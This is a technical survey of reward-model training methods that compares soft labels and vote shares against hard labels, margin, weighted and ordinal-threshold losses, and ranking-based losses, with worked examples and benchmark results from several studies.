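Overconfidence that varies with the strength of the preference can still reverse the order of two responses when that order depends on a chain of comparisons. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.65 for A over B, 0.6 for A over D and 0.6 for D over C. B's reward is then 0.62 below A's, and C's is 0.81 below A's. If the judge reports 0.6 correctly but inflates 0.65 to 0.75, B's reward drops to 1.10 below A's and B ranks below C, even though the judge still gives stronger preferences higher probabilities.

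### A judge's doubt and people's disagreement

When an AI judge gives A a probability of 0.6, it may mean that the judge expects 60% of people to prefer A, or that it is only 60% sure that everyone would prefer A. Suppose each of 100 pairs contains one correct proof and one incorrect proof, and the judge can barely tell them apart. If it gives A a probability of 0.6 every time and A is correct in 60 of the pairs, the judge is perfectly calibrated. But if informed annotators would all choose the correct proof, the true probability for each pair is 1 or 0, so every label is wrong.

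A reward model trained on these labels would learn the same gap of 0.41 for every pair, even if it could learn to recognize the errors from expert votes, which would favour A in some pairs and B in others. Calibration is therefore a weaker condition than the one in Liu and colleagues' theorem, because a calibrated label only has to be right on average across all the pairs that receive it. The theorem requires labels to be right on average for each pair.

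On matters of taste, a judge can be confident even when people disagree. People may divide evenly between a formal answer and a friendly one, while the judge gives the friendly answer a probability of 0.95 every time. Training the judge on votes from many people, as Li and colleagues did with simulated votes, rewards it for predicting that split.

Averaging over both orders can also make a judge's position bias look like divided preferences. A judge that always chooses the first output gives every pair an average of 0.5, so the reward model learns equal scores for the two outputs, although the judge has provided no information about either. Developers can detect this if they keep both probabilities. If A gets 0.5 in each position, people may be divided, but if A gets 0.95 when shown first and 0.05 when shown second, the average of 0.5 reflects only position bias.

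### Groups with opposite preferences

A reward model that gives each output a single score cannot serve users with opposite preferences, even if the vote shares it learns from are accurate. Suppose 60% of users want short answers and 40% want long ones. The model can match this split by scoring short answers 0.41 higher. But it then ranks short answers higher for every user, and best-of-N sampling always returns a short answer if the candidates are otherwise equal. If users divide evenly, short and long answers get equal scores, just as they would if nobody cared about length.

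Halpern and colleagues instead train several reward models and give each one a weight. They aim for pairwise calibration, which means that the total weight of the models that score A higher equals the share of annotators who prefer A. In the example, a model that scores short answers higher would have a weight of 0.6, and one that scores long answers higher would have a weight of 0.4.

Several models together can also represent a majority cycle. If three equally weighted models rank the outputs A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B, then two-thirds of them rank A above B, two-thirds rank B above C, and two-thirds rank C above A.

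Training adds one model at a time and does not require knowing who cast which vote. The first model learns from the vote shares. Each later model learns from the remainder, which is the vote share for A minus the weighted share of existing models that rank A higher. For example, if A is the short answer and the first model ranks it higher, the weighted share is 1. With a vote share of 0.6, the remainder is −0.4, which pushes the second model towards the long answer. The procedure recalculates all the weights after each addition.

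Halpern and colleagues prove that about 1/(4ε) reward models can achieve an average squared error of ε, however large the population, so five models can achieve 0.05. They prove this by drawing annotators at random and giving each one a reward model, much as a small poll estimates the views of a large population. The proof shows that a good set of models exists, but not that training will find it. They also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP.

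They tested the procedure with reward models built from Llama 3 8B on four datasets. Under their scoring, sets of two to four models matched the vote shares on held-out prompts better than any single model could, and the gains levelled off at around six models. However, the scoring treats a single model as giving its preferred output 100% of the vote. If the vote on a pair splits 60–40, that model has a squared error of 0.16 even when it picks the majority's choice. A Bradley–Terry reward model that predicts 0.6 for the same pair has no error. The experiment therefore does not show that several models predict vote shares better than one reward model trained on soft labels.

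Vote shares on pairs also do not determine what people would choose from a larger set. If half of users rank three outputs A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. The same is true if half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Nobody in the first population would choose B from all three, but half of the second would. Halpern and colleagues note that developers who need this information have to collect full rankings or ask people to pick the best of several outputs.

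## How much do soft labels improve ranking accuracy in experiments?

In experiments that kept the cross-entropy loss fixed and changed only the labels, soft labels raised RewardBench accuracy by as much as 5 points in some cases and lowered it by as much as 14 in others. The result depends partly on which hard labels they are compared with. Soft labels usually compare better against sampled votes than against majority labels, because sampled votes are noisier.

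### Exact probabilities against sampled votes

The largest well-replicated gain comes from an experiment in which Liu and colleagues tested their theorem on finer labels. They replaced the labels in the Skywork preference dataset, a curated public collection of nominally 80,000 pairs (77,016 in the released version), with probabilities. To get these, they used a 27-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same dataset to score both outputs in each pair, then converted the gap between the scores into a probability.

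Liu and colleagues turned each probability into four kinds of label. The exact label is the probability itself, and the binary label is one random vote drawn with that probability. The three-level label can be 0, 0.5 or 1, and the five-level label can be 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 or 1. Each of these is drawn at random from the nearest levels above and below the probability, weighted so that the average label equals the probability. They trained Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B five times on each kind of label, holding out 1,024 random pairs each time.

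| Label | Llama 1B, held-out pairs | Llama 1B, RewardBench | Gemma 2B, held-out pairs | Gemma 2B, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary (one sampled vote) | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |
| Three-level | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| Five-level | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

On RewardBench, training on exact probabilities beat training on sampled votes by 5.3 points for Llama and 4.6 for Gemma. The standard deviation between runs was at most 1.1 points, so these gains are unlikely to be due to chance. On held-out pairs from the same dataset, the gains were only 0.5 and 0.3 points, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.8, so they may be due to chance. The gains are plausibly smaller there because each held-out pair resembles many training pairs, whose random label errors cancel out. RewardBench may depend on distinctions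 that few training pairs cover.

Most of the gain came from adding a third level, as expected from the variance of the labels. For a pair with a probability of 0.65, the variance is 0.23 for a binary label, 0.05 for a three-level label, 0.02 for a five-level label and zero for the exact probability. The third level therefore removes about three-quarters of the variance on this pair. In the experiment, it produced two-thirds of the RewardBench gain for Llama and three-quarters for Gemma. A vote share from four annotators has a variance of 0.06 on the same pair, so it should work about as well as a three-level label, but it requires four votes.

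### How much noise did the binary labels contain?

The 27-billion-parameter teacher's original probabilities were mostly close to 1, so Liu and colleagues made the binary labels noisier by dividing every score gap by 6.67 before converting it to a probability. The most common probabilities were then between 0.6 and 0.7, more like those in existing datasets of graded preferences.

After this change, a pair that the teacher had put at 98–2 became 65–35, so a sampled vote contradicted the teacher 35% of the time instead of 2%. Liu and colleagues aimed for about half of the three-level labels to be ties, which implies an average probability of 0.75 for the teacher's preferred output, so about a quarter of the binary labels contradicted the teacher. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026), which studies training on annotators' votes in classification, shows that sampling adds no variance to the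 gradient when annotators agree, and adds more variance as they disagree more. So with less scaling, Liu and colleagues would probably have found a smaller gain.

The experiments did not include training on majority labels, but the one with ties came close. The training set without ties had 32,768 pairs, and its hard labels never contradicted the teacher. With these labels, Llama scored 76.6% on RewardBench and Gemma 83.2%, about the same as with 76,000 sampled votes.

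More pairs would probably have raised those scores. When half of the 32,768 labels were ties, roughly the mix in the full three-level dataset, Llama scored 75.5% and Gemma 82.8%. With the full dataset, they scored 80.2% and 85.8%. If noise-free hard labels gained as much from the extra pairs, they would reach about 81% and 86%, within a percentage point of the scores with exact probabilities. This suggests that majority labels could have closed most of the gap, but the estimate is rough because some results varied by almost 2 points between runs and the pairs without ties were clearer on average.

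Llama's results with ties were as mixed as Gemma's. Its RewardBench score barely changed with 25% ties (76.7%), fell with 50%, and rose to 77.5% with 75%. Its accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 92.2% without ties to 93.4% with either 25% or 50% ties.

They also repeated the main experiment on Llama with a hinge loss, which stops increasing the preferred output's lead once it reaches a set margin, here 2. This margin is the same for every label above 0.5, and the label affects only how strongly each pair moves the model towards it. Exact probabilities still gave higher ranking accuracy than sampled votes, 78.0% compared with 75.8%. Accurate soft labels can therefore help by reducing noise even when the loss does not train the model to match preference strength.

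The comparison may also favour exact probabilities because Liu and colleagues chose the learning rate and other settings by the loss on those labels.

### How much of the gain is the teacher's knowledge?

Both students in each comparison learned from the same teacher, so access to the teacher cannot by itself explain the gain. Exact probabilities transfer the teacher's knowledge more efficiently because they avoid sampling noise. The teacher ranked first on RewardBench when Liu and colleagues chose it, so transferring more of its knowledge should have helped especially on that test.

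The experiment therefore compares a strong teacher's probabilities with random votes from the same teacher. It does not measure what a developer would gain by keeping the vote shares of a few human annotators. It also does not show how much the teacher added overall, because it includes no student trained on the dataset's original labels.

*An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) compared image classifiers trained on the original labels, on the majority choice of new human annotators, and on the full distribution of those annotators' answers (soft labels). The difference between the first two measures the effect of relabelling, and the difference between the last two measures the effect of soft labels. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, almost all of the gain came from soft labels, since the original labels were already reliable.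 The benefit of soft labels was larger on a more ambiguous set of digits.

A reward model could respond differently from an image classifier, because it has to learn one consistent score for each output, while the classifier predicts the label distribution directly. But the same three-way comparison would be easy to run on preference data.

### Soft and hard labels from the same ratings

In one of the earlier comparisons, *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts in which GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 10. They derived the labels from these ratings rather than from sampled votes. The hard label names the response with the higher rating. The soft label is σ(γm), where $m$ is the difference between the ratings and γ controls how quickly the probability approaches 1 as $m$ grows. In their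 illustration, a difference of 3 points gives a label of 0.7 and a difference of 9 gives 0.95.

Soft labels raised the RewardBench score from 63.6 to 65.7 for Gemma 2B and from 73.3 to 74.6 for Gemma 7B. The 7B model's score rose from 64.7 to 70.0 on hard chat, from 74.4 to 77.8 on safety and from 60.3 to 64.8 on older preference sets, but fell from 70.2 to 64.1 on reasoning. The score on reasoning possibly fell because a judge can give two solutions similar ratings even when one contains a fatal error, so the difference in ratings understates the difference in quality.

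Kim and colleagues also trained language models with DPO and ranked answers by the models' implicit rewards. Soft labels raised accuracy by 2.9 points for Gemma 2B, 2.6 for Gemma 7B and 0.9 for Llama 3 8B. Across all five comparisons, soft labels improved accuracy by 0.9 to 2.9 points. This consistency is better evidence than any single gain, although all five comparisons used the same dataset and GPT-4 ratings. The soft-label models also had an extra setting to tune, γ, which Kim and colleagues chose by its accuracy on validation data.

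The improvement in calibration was clearer. On the older preference sets, soft labels reduced the expected calibration error of the 7B DPO model from 0.198 to 0.097. In the third pass through the data, the model's reward gaps widened sharply with hard labels, a sign of overfitting, but stayed moderate with soft labels.

Reduced overconfidence could also explain part of the gain in accuracy. Kim and colleagues tested ordinary label smoothing only with DPO, where it made the language model's answers worse, so their reward-model results lack this control. *Same Target, Different Basins* includes a stricter control that shuffles the vote distributions across examples, which preserves the overall amount of disagreement but removes the information about each example. A similar control for preferences would keep each pair's winner and shuffle only the confidence in that winner. If the shuffled labels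 worked as well as the real ones, the information about individual pairs would not be the cause of the improvement.

### Soft labels from estimated data quality

Soft labels can be made without a stronger teacher model. In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers, shuffling the pairs differently for each model. For each pair, they averaged the ten reward gaps (recorded winner minus recorded loser) and applied the logistic function to get a soft label. If the average gap is negative, the label falls below 0.5 and training favours the recorded loser.

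The average gap was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, even though the models had trained on those labels. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4 label a separate validation set, which they sorted by average gap and split into groups of 500 pairs. GPT-4's agreement with the human labels fell as the average gap fell, from 96% in the group with the largest gap to 54% in the group closest to zero and 16% in the group with the most negative gap.

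Validation accuracy with hard labels peaked after about 4,500 training steps and then fell substantially, while accuracy with soft labels remained stable. The same pattern appeared with the original human labels, with GPT-4's labels, and on the pairs where the two agreed.

At its peak, however, the hard-label model matched the original human labels better than the soft-label model. Wang and colleagues attribute this to noise, because the advantage disappeared on the two validation sets that used GPT-4. Random mistakes would not help a model predict labels on new pairs, so the "noise" must include habits that annotators share. Some of these habits may be biases, and others may be real preferences that GPT-4's labels don't reflect.

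Some of this benefit is available without soft labels. A developer using hard labels would avoid most of the later decline by stopping at the peak. Hard labels also stayed stable when Wang and colleagues reversed the winner in the 10% of pairs with the lowest average gap. Much of the benefit may therefore come from correcting wrong labels, which does not require probabilities.

In *RM-Distiller*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) included this soft-label method among their baselines. They trained Qwen2.5 3B on 10,000 examples from the Skywork dataset, with GPT-4o or Qwen3 14B as the teacher. The table gives average scores on RewardBench.

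| Source of the hard labels | Teacher for the soft-label method | Hard labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 70.3 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 14B | 71.8 | 72.5 |
| Original dataset | GPT-4o | 73.8 | 77.0 |
| Original dataset | Qwen3 14B | 73.8 | 79.3 |

Soft labels improved ranking accuracy by about a point when the same teacher also supplied the hard labels. They improved it by 3.2 and 5.5 points over the dataset's own labels, but much of that difference could come from filtering and the teacher's knowledge. The soft-label training used only pairs where the teacher's preference matched the recorded winner, while the hard-label baseline apparently used no teacher.

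The advantage over the dataset's labels also depended on the test. On RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models detect subtle errors without being swayed by style, soft labels scored 1.2 points lower than the dataset's labels with GPT-4o and 0.8 points higher with Qwen3. When the teacher supplied both kinds of label, soft labels again scored about a point higher than binary ones.

### Vote shares against majority labels

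Datasets with several votes per pair allow a more direct test. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Llama models on about 8,000 pairs from MultiPref, 9,000 from HelpSteer2, 20,000 from HelpSteer3 and 40,000 from PersonalLLM. The votes in the first three datasets came from people, and those in PersonalLLM came from ten existing reward models.

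For each dataset, one reward model was trained on vote shares and another on majority labels, both with the same Bradley–Terry loss. The table shows their accuracy on RewardBench and PPE-P, a test set of human preferences. The last column gives the accuracy of a version of Fang and colleagues' method, described below.

| Model | Training data | RewardBench, majority labels | RewardBench, vote shares | PPE-P, majority labels | PPE-P, vote shares | RewardBench, their method |
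|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | MultiPref | 58.6% | 44.7% | 56.2% | 55.6% | 67.0% |
| Llama 1B | HelpSteer2 | 73.5% | 72.2% | 57.4% | 57.3% | 74.9% |
| Llama 1B | HelpSteer3 | 64.8% | 69.1% | 59.0% | 59.0% | 71.6% |
| Llama 1B | PersonalLLM | 68.6% | 71.3% | 58.5% | 57.5% | 71.7% |
| Llama 3B | MultiPref | 75.9% | 71.7% | 57.1% | 59.3% | 82.1% |
| Llama 3B | HelpSteer3 | 77.7% | 79.4% | 60.3% | 60.9% | 82.7% |
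| Llama 8B | MultiPref | 69.0% | 72.6% | 59.9% | 60.4% | 82.9% |
| Llama 8B | HelpSteer2 | 85.1% | 87.1% | 60.0% | 60.4% | 88.0% |

On RewardBench, vote shares did better in five of these eight cases, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, and worse in three, by 1.3 to 13.9 points. On PPE-P, the two kinds of label were within a point of each other in seven cases, and vote shares were 2.2 points ahead in the eighth. These results don't support expecting a 5-point gain from keeping human vote shares.

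The largest loss, 13.9 points with the 1B model on MultiPref, may reflect weak training rather than a problem with the vote shares. When the reward gap is zero, a vote share of 0.75 pushes the scores apart half as hard as a majority label does. Fang and colleagues used the same learning rate for every model and trained for only two passes through MultiPref, so the 1B model may have learned too little from the vote shares. With larger models, the MultiPref result improved to 4.2 points behind majority labels at 3B and 3.6 points ahead at 8B. On HelpSteer3, however, the gain was larger at 1B than at 3B.

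Two of Fang and colleagues' design choices may have reduced the advantage of vote shares. They discarded evenly split pairs, which a soft label can represent but a majority label cannot. They also saved the model every 50 steps and kept the version that did best on validation data, which protects hard-label models from the late decline that Wang and colleagues observed.

Vote shares improved calibration more often than ranking. They gave a lower Brier score on RewardBench in six of the eight cases. The 1B model trained on MultiPref with vote shares ordered fewer than half of the pairs correctly, yet its Brier score was 0.26, compared with 0.31 for the majority-label model, which ordered far more pairs correctly. Predicting 0.5 for every pair would give an even lower score of 0.25.

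Fang and colleagues' own method did better than either kind of label in all eight cases, but it uses extra information. Their reward model predicts an average reward and a spread for each output. It learns from vote shares and from two coarse labels per output, which record whether the output's quality exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a high one. In the version shown here, an existing Skywork reward model supplied the coarse labels.

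That Skywork model itself scores 93.1% on RewardBench, so the student again learned from a strong teacher. Without the coarse labels, the same design was sometimes better and sometimes worse than the ordinary reward model trained on vote shares, so most of the gain in the last column seems to come from the coarse labels.

### A case where hard labels won clearly

Soft labels can do worse than binary ones when every item has a correct answer. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared the two kinds of label for process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution. To label a step, the researchers had a language model complete the solution eight times from that point. The soft label was the share of completions that reached the right answer, an estimate of the chance of success from that step.

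With 3 million training examples, soft and hard labels gave similar results. After filtering removed noisy examples and left 1.5 million, hard labels did substantially better. According to the paper, a step is either correct or incorrect, while the chance of finishing the problem also depends on how hard the remaining steps are. A correct step early in a difficult problem can therefore get a low soft label. Eight completions also give only a rough estimate of the chance of finishing.

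These models judge single steps instead of comparing two outputs, so the result does not transfer directly to preference data. But the same problem can arise with soft labels from a judge that can barely tell a correct proof from an incorrect one.

### Dataset size and repeated runs

If soft labels work by reducing noise, their advantage should be largest when comparisons are scarce and shrink as the dataset grows. Testing this requires training reward models on soft and binary labels at several dataset sizes, with enough repeated runs to distinguish the effect from chance.

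Kaufmann and colleagues came close to measuring how many comparisons soft labels save. They used simulated response times and measured accuracy at several dataset sizes over 100 runs, with simulated annotators who made mistakes on about 8% of pairs in the noisy settings. But their method learns from the order of preference strengths with a different loss, and their reward model was a network with one small hidden layer. The saving they found therefore does not show how many comparisons soft labels would save for a language model.

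Zhou and colleagues also reduced their training data to 1,000 prompts. The hard-label model's score fell from 70.3 to 50.3 with GPT-4o as the teacher, and from 71.8 to 64.6 with Qwen3. Their full method, which uses soft labels, still scored about 76 with either teacher. But it also rewrites answers, changes the loss and trains the model to imitate the teacher's text, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of soft labels.

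Small gains are also hard to interpret without repeated runs. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the standard deviation of RewardBench accuracy reached 1.8 points among models trained on the same kind of label. Many of the gains in the other studies are no larger than that, and Kim, Zhou, Fang and their respective colleagues each report only one score per setting in their main comparisons. A gain of 1 or 2 points there could easily disappear in another run.

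A follow-up experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that, for a fixed number of votes, collecting one vote per pair works better than collecting several votes each on fewer pairs. Their main comparison had used different training methods for single votes and vote shares, so they also trained the AI judge on vote shares with the same reward they had used for single votes. This judge did better than the untrained judge but worse than the one trained on single votes. Both datasets contained 50,000 votes, but the single votes covered ten times as many pairs, and Li and colleagues attribute the better result to this greater variety. The result still needs a test with human votes and an ordinary reward model.

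## Do other training losses use preference strength better?

Soft labels record preference strength and leave the cross-entropy loss unchanged. Several other methods keep the hard label for the winner and change the loss so that strong preferences move the scores differently from weak ones. In direct comparisons, some of these losses produced better rankings than soft labels made from the same annotations, but the best loss depended on the model and the benchmark.

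### Margins and weights

In 2023, Meta's Llama 2 team subtracted a margin from the reward gap before calculating the loss. If A won the comparison and $m$ is a number that grows with the stated strength, the margin loss is

$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma(\Delta - m).$$

When a margin is subtracted from the reward gap, a gap equal to the margin gives the same loss as a gap of zero under the ordinary hard-label loss. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Llama 2 team tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for answers rated from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better".

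Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, multiplied the loss by the strength instead:

$$L_{\text{weighted}} = -m \log \sigma(\Delta).$$

A pair with $m = 3$ then counts as much as three copies of it. The table compares the push on the reward gap under each method, with $m = 1$ for "slightly better" and $m = 3$ for "much better". The soft labels, 0.75 and 0.95, come from a published scheme that Afsharrad and colleagues quote.

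| Method | Push at gap −3 | Push at gap 1 | Push at gap 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label, any strength | +0.95 | +0.27 | +0.05 |
| Margin, slightly better | +0.98 | +0.50 | +0.12 |
| Margin, much better | +1.00 | +0.88 | +0.50 |
| Weight, slightly better | +0.95 | +0.27 | +0.05 |
| Weight, much better | +2.86 | +0.81 | +0.14 |
| Soft label 0.75, slightly better | +0.70 | +0.02 | −0.20 |
| Soft label 0.95, much better | +0.90 | +0.22 | 0.00 |

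Only the soft labels can narrow a reward gap that already favours the winner. The margin mostly strengthens the training signal on pairs the model already ranks correctly, while the weight strengthens it most on pairs the model ranks badly wrong. Wang and colleagues consider this an advantage of the weight. They add that the weighted loss gives less influence to slight preferences, where annotators make more mistakes.

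Neither loss has a finite target for a single answer, but both can still order outputs that nobody compared. When the score gap $\Delta$ is large, the ordinary loss is close to $e^{-\Delta}$ and the margin loss is close to $e^{m}e^{-\Delta}$, so a margin of $m$ acts like a weight of $e^{m}$. Suppose A is slightly better than B and much better than C, and the three scores can move independently. Both of A's leads keep growing during training, but the difference between them, which is B's lead over C, settles. That lead settles at log 3, or about 1.10, with weights of 1 and 3, and at 2 with margins of 1 and 3.

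When annotators disagree, the weighted loss and the margin loss can rank the same two responses in opposite orders. Suppose 60% of annotators find A slightly better and 40% find B much better. The weighted loss gives the votes for B two-thirds of the total weight, so B's reward ends up 0.69 above A's. The margin loss puts A's reward 0.40 above B's, because a margin can never raise the gradient from one vote above 1.

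Wang and colleagues compared the losses on 6,766 training pairs from HelpSteer2, using a reward model built from Llama 3.1 70B. The ordinary hard-label loss and the margin loss both scored 91.5 on RewardBench, and the weighted loss scored 92.7. They repeated the test starting from a reward model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings, which scored 93.0. After training on the comparisons, it scored 92.7 with the ordinary loss, 93.0 with the margin loss and 93.7 with the weighted loss.

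These differences are small, and chance plays a larger role in them because Wang and colleagues chose among several saved versions of each model by RewardBench score. The comparison also didn't test soft labels, and it left out the pairs where soft labels differ most from hard labels. Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar annotators' answers for each pair, then dropped pairs with an average near zero (22%) and pairs where even those three answers were far apart (10%).

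### Thresholds learned from the data

The developer has to guess the margin, weight or probability for each grade. Afsharrad and colleagues instead learn the meaning of each grade during training, using a statistical method called ordinal regression. They use the cut-off model with logistic errors, in which thresholds determine which grade the annotator's perceived gap falls into.

With $K$ grades in A's favour and thresholds $\zeta_1 < \dots < \zeta_K$, the probability of grade $k$ is

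$$P(\text{grade } k) = \sigma(\zeta_{k+1} - \Delta) - \sigma(\zeta_k - \Delta), \qquad \zeta_{K+1} = \infty.$$

The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the recorded grade. Suppose the thresholds for "slightly better", "better" and "much better" are 0.3, 1.5 and 3, with the same values on B's side. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, the probabilities are 0.29 that the annotator grades A slightly better, 0.26 for better, 0.12 for much better, 0.12 for a tie and 0.21 for any preference for B. With a single threshold at zero, the model becomes the Bradley–Terry model.

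For a grade between two finite thresholds, the loss is lowest when the score gap is halfway between them. In the example, the target gap is 0.9 for "slightly better" and 2.25 for "better". A soft label also sets a finite target, such as 1.10 for a label of 0.75, but with thresholds the data determine the target. The top grade's target is still infinite. Once every training gap lies in the right range, doubling all the scores and thresholds lowers the loss, so both can grow without limit. Afsharrad and colleagues add a penalty for large thresholds to prevent this.

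They tested three versions. The symmetric version uses the same thresholds whichever output wins, while the asymmetric version learns separate ones for the two sides. The all-threshold loss adds a logistic penalty for every threshold. Each penalty is large when the gap lies on the wrong side of that threshold, so an error of three grades receives a larger total penalty than an error of one. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Zephyr 7B on each of two datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The table averages the six results for each loss.

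| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | 74.2 | 59.9 |
| Margin | 75.4 | 62.8 |
| Weight | 76.8 | 62.0 |
| Thresholds, symmetric | 78.5 | 63.8 |
| Thresholds, asymmetric | 75.1 | 60.1 |
| All-threshold loss | 75.3 | 60.7 |

(For one soft-label model, the paper prints a RewardBench average of 69.4, but its four category scores average 71.9. The table uses 71.9.)

Symmetric thresholds beat soft labels in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, but were the best method in only seven. On RewardBench, the difference ranged from 12 points in favor of symmetric thresholds with Llama on HelpSteer2 to 4 points in favor of soft labels with Zephyr on the same data. The weighted loss did best on Mistral and soft labels did best on Zephyr, even though Zephyr is a further-trained version of Mistral. Because the differences are so erratic and each setting has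 only one score, they probably include a lot of chance.

Soft labels did worst on average, but the test used fixed probabilities assigned to grades, so it does not show how vote shares would have compared. If annotators call an answer "slightly better" when 90% of people would prefer it, a fixed label of 0.75 trains the model towards the wrong reward gap, whereas learned thresholds can adjust.

The main comparison also omits ordinary hard labels, but Afsharrad and colleagues include them in a separate analysis. With Llama and HelpSteer2, the hard-label model misordered 433 RewardBench pairs and the symmetric-threshold model misordered 282. The average score gap in misordered pairs fell from 3.83 to 0.50, which they describe as an 87% reduction in the severity of errors. But the penalty on thresholds also keeps the scores small. The drop in the number of misordered pairs is better evidence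 of improvement, because dividing all the hard-label model's scores by eight would shrink its gaps by about as much without correcting the order of any pair.

Fitting the thresholds after training worked much less well than learning them jointly with the scores. Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models with margins, weights or soft labels, then fitted thresholds to their fixed scores and predicted the grades of 448 test pairs. The predictions were within one grade 49% of the time for the margin model, 48% for the soft-label model and 37% for the weighted model, compared with 73% for jointly learned thresholds.

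Part of that advantage comes from how poorly the models with thresholds added later predicted strength. In the annotations that Wang and colleagues describe, about 22% of pairs are ties and 33% are slight preferences. If the test pairs have a similar mix, answering "equal" every time would be within one grade about 55% of the time, more often than any of those models. Joint learning beats that guess, so the model has learned something about strength.

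The symmetric version also tolerated consistent misuse of the scale. When Afsharrad and colleagues moved every training label by one grade, its RewardBench average stayed between 80.8 and 84.6, compared with 84.3 for the original labels. Fixed soft labels cannot adjust to such a shift.

### A probability for each rating

Every method so far gives an output one score. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives it a probability for each rating from 1 to 9. A language model reads the prompt and the answer, and the method takes the probabilities that it assigns to the digits 1 to 9 as the next token, rescaled to add up to 1. If the two ratings are independent, the probability that A has the higher one is

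$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sum_{s=2}^{9} p_A(s) \sum_{t=1}^{s-1} p_B(t).$$

Suppose A's rating is equally likely to be 7 or 8, and B's is equally likely to be 6 or 7. A has the higher rating with probability 0.75, and the two tie with probability 0.25. The loss is minus the logarithm of 0.75. The method ranks outputs by their average rating, here 7.5 for A and 6.5 for B. The Bradley–Terry model is a special case in which quality is continuous and follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, with the same shape for every output.

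This loss uses only the winner. It shifts probability towards a rating of 9 for A and 1 for B, whether annotators called A slightly or much better, although the scale limits the gap to 8. A further method, region flooding tuning, accounts for strength by using a label of "good", "normal" or "bad" for each answer. It steers good answers towards ratings of 7–9, normal ones towards 4–6 and bad ones towards 1–3, so the gap between a good and a bad answer ends up wider than the gap between a good and a normal one.

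On the same 32-billion-parameter model, replacing the rating loss with the Bradley–Terry loss reduced accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points across the benchmarks. A test on role-playing conversations, using a 7-billion-parameter model and a mixture of role-play and general data, also included a margin. Pairwise accuracy was 73.8% for the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, 75.3% with a margin, 74.4% for the rating loss and 75.8% for the rating loss with quality labels. Adding a margin to the Bradley–Terry loss is a much simpler change than switching to the rating loss with quality labels, and it raised accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 2.0.

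The quality labels raised the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on PPE Correctness, a benchmark of answers with checkable solutions, from 66.1% to 67.3%, but lowered its accuracy on RewardBench from 91.3% to 88.9%. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* attributes the mixed results to coarse AI-written quality labels for the general data. Its main comparisons do not include soft labels.

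### Ranking the comparisons

All the methods that use stated strength assume that a grade means the same thing for every annotator. *ResponseRank*, by Kaufmann and colleagues, drops this assumption. It uses only the order of the strength signals within each group of comparable answers, such as those of one annotator. Stronger preferences must have stronger signals, but the method does not require a probability or reward gap for each signal.

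In the paper's example, one annotator makes four comparisons, and response time indicates the strength of each preference. The annotator takes 1.2 seconds to prefer $a_1$ to $b_1$, 1.7 seconds to prefer $a_2$ to $b_2$, 1.7 seconds to prefer $b_3$ to $a_3$, and 2.3 seconds to prefer $b_4$ to $a_4$. The method expresses each comparison as a gap, the winner's score minus the loser's, so the third gap is the score of $b_3$ minus that of $a_3$. It then ranks the comparisons from fastest to slowest and adds an anchor at the bottom, an imaginary item whose gap is fixed at zero.

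Training fits this ranking with the Plackett–Luce model, which builds a ranking by choosing one item at a time from those that remain. For $k$ comparisons with gaps $s_1, \dots, s_k$, listed from strongest to weakest, the probability of the ranking is

$$P = \prod_{j=1}^{k} \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_j} + e^{s_{j+1}} + \dots + e^{s_k} + 1},$$

where the 1 is the anchor's $e^0$. The paper gives illustrative gaps of 1.7, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5. With these, the chance of choosing the first comparison is 5.47/13.30, or 0.41. The next three factors are 0.35, 0.48 and 0.62, which makes the probability of the whole ranking 0.043 and the loss 3.15. If all the gaps were zero, every order of the five items would be equally likely, with a probability of 1/120, or 0.008.

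(The second and third comparisons have the same printed time. In practice, the method puts tied comparisons in separate rankings.)

The anchor makes the model learn which response won as well as how strongly it was preferred. If the model scores the winner below the loser, the predicted gap is negative and the comparison falls below the anchor, which makes the target ranking less likely. With only one comparison, the formula reduces to $e^{s}/(e^{s}+1) = \sigma(s)$, so the loss is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. A developer can therefore mix comparisons with and without a strength signal.

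The push on each gap shows how the ranking changes what the model learns.

| Comparison | Response time | Current gap | Push with a hard label | Push with the ranking loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ over $b_1$ | 1.2 s | 1.7 | +0.15 | +0.59 |
| $a_2$ over $b_2$ | 1.7 s | 1.0 | +0.27 | +0.45 |
| $b_3$ over $a_3$ | 1.7 s | 0.9 | +0.29 | +0.02 |
| $b_4$ over $a_4$ | 2.3 s | 0.5 | +0.38 | −0.28 |

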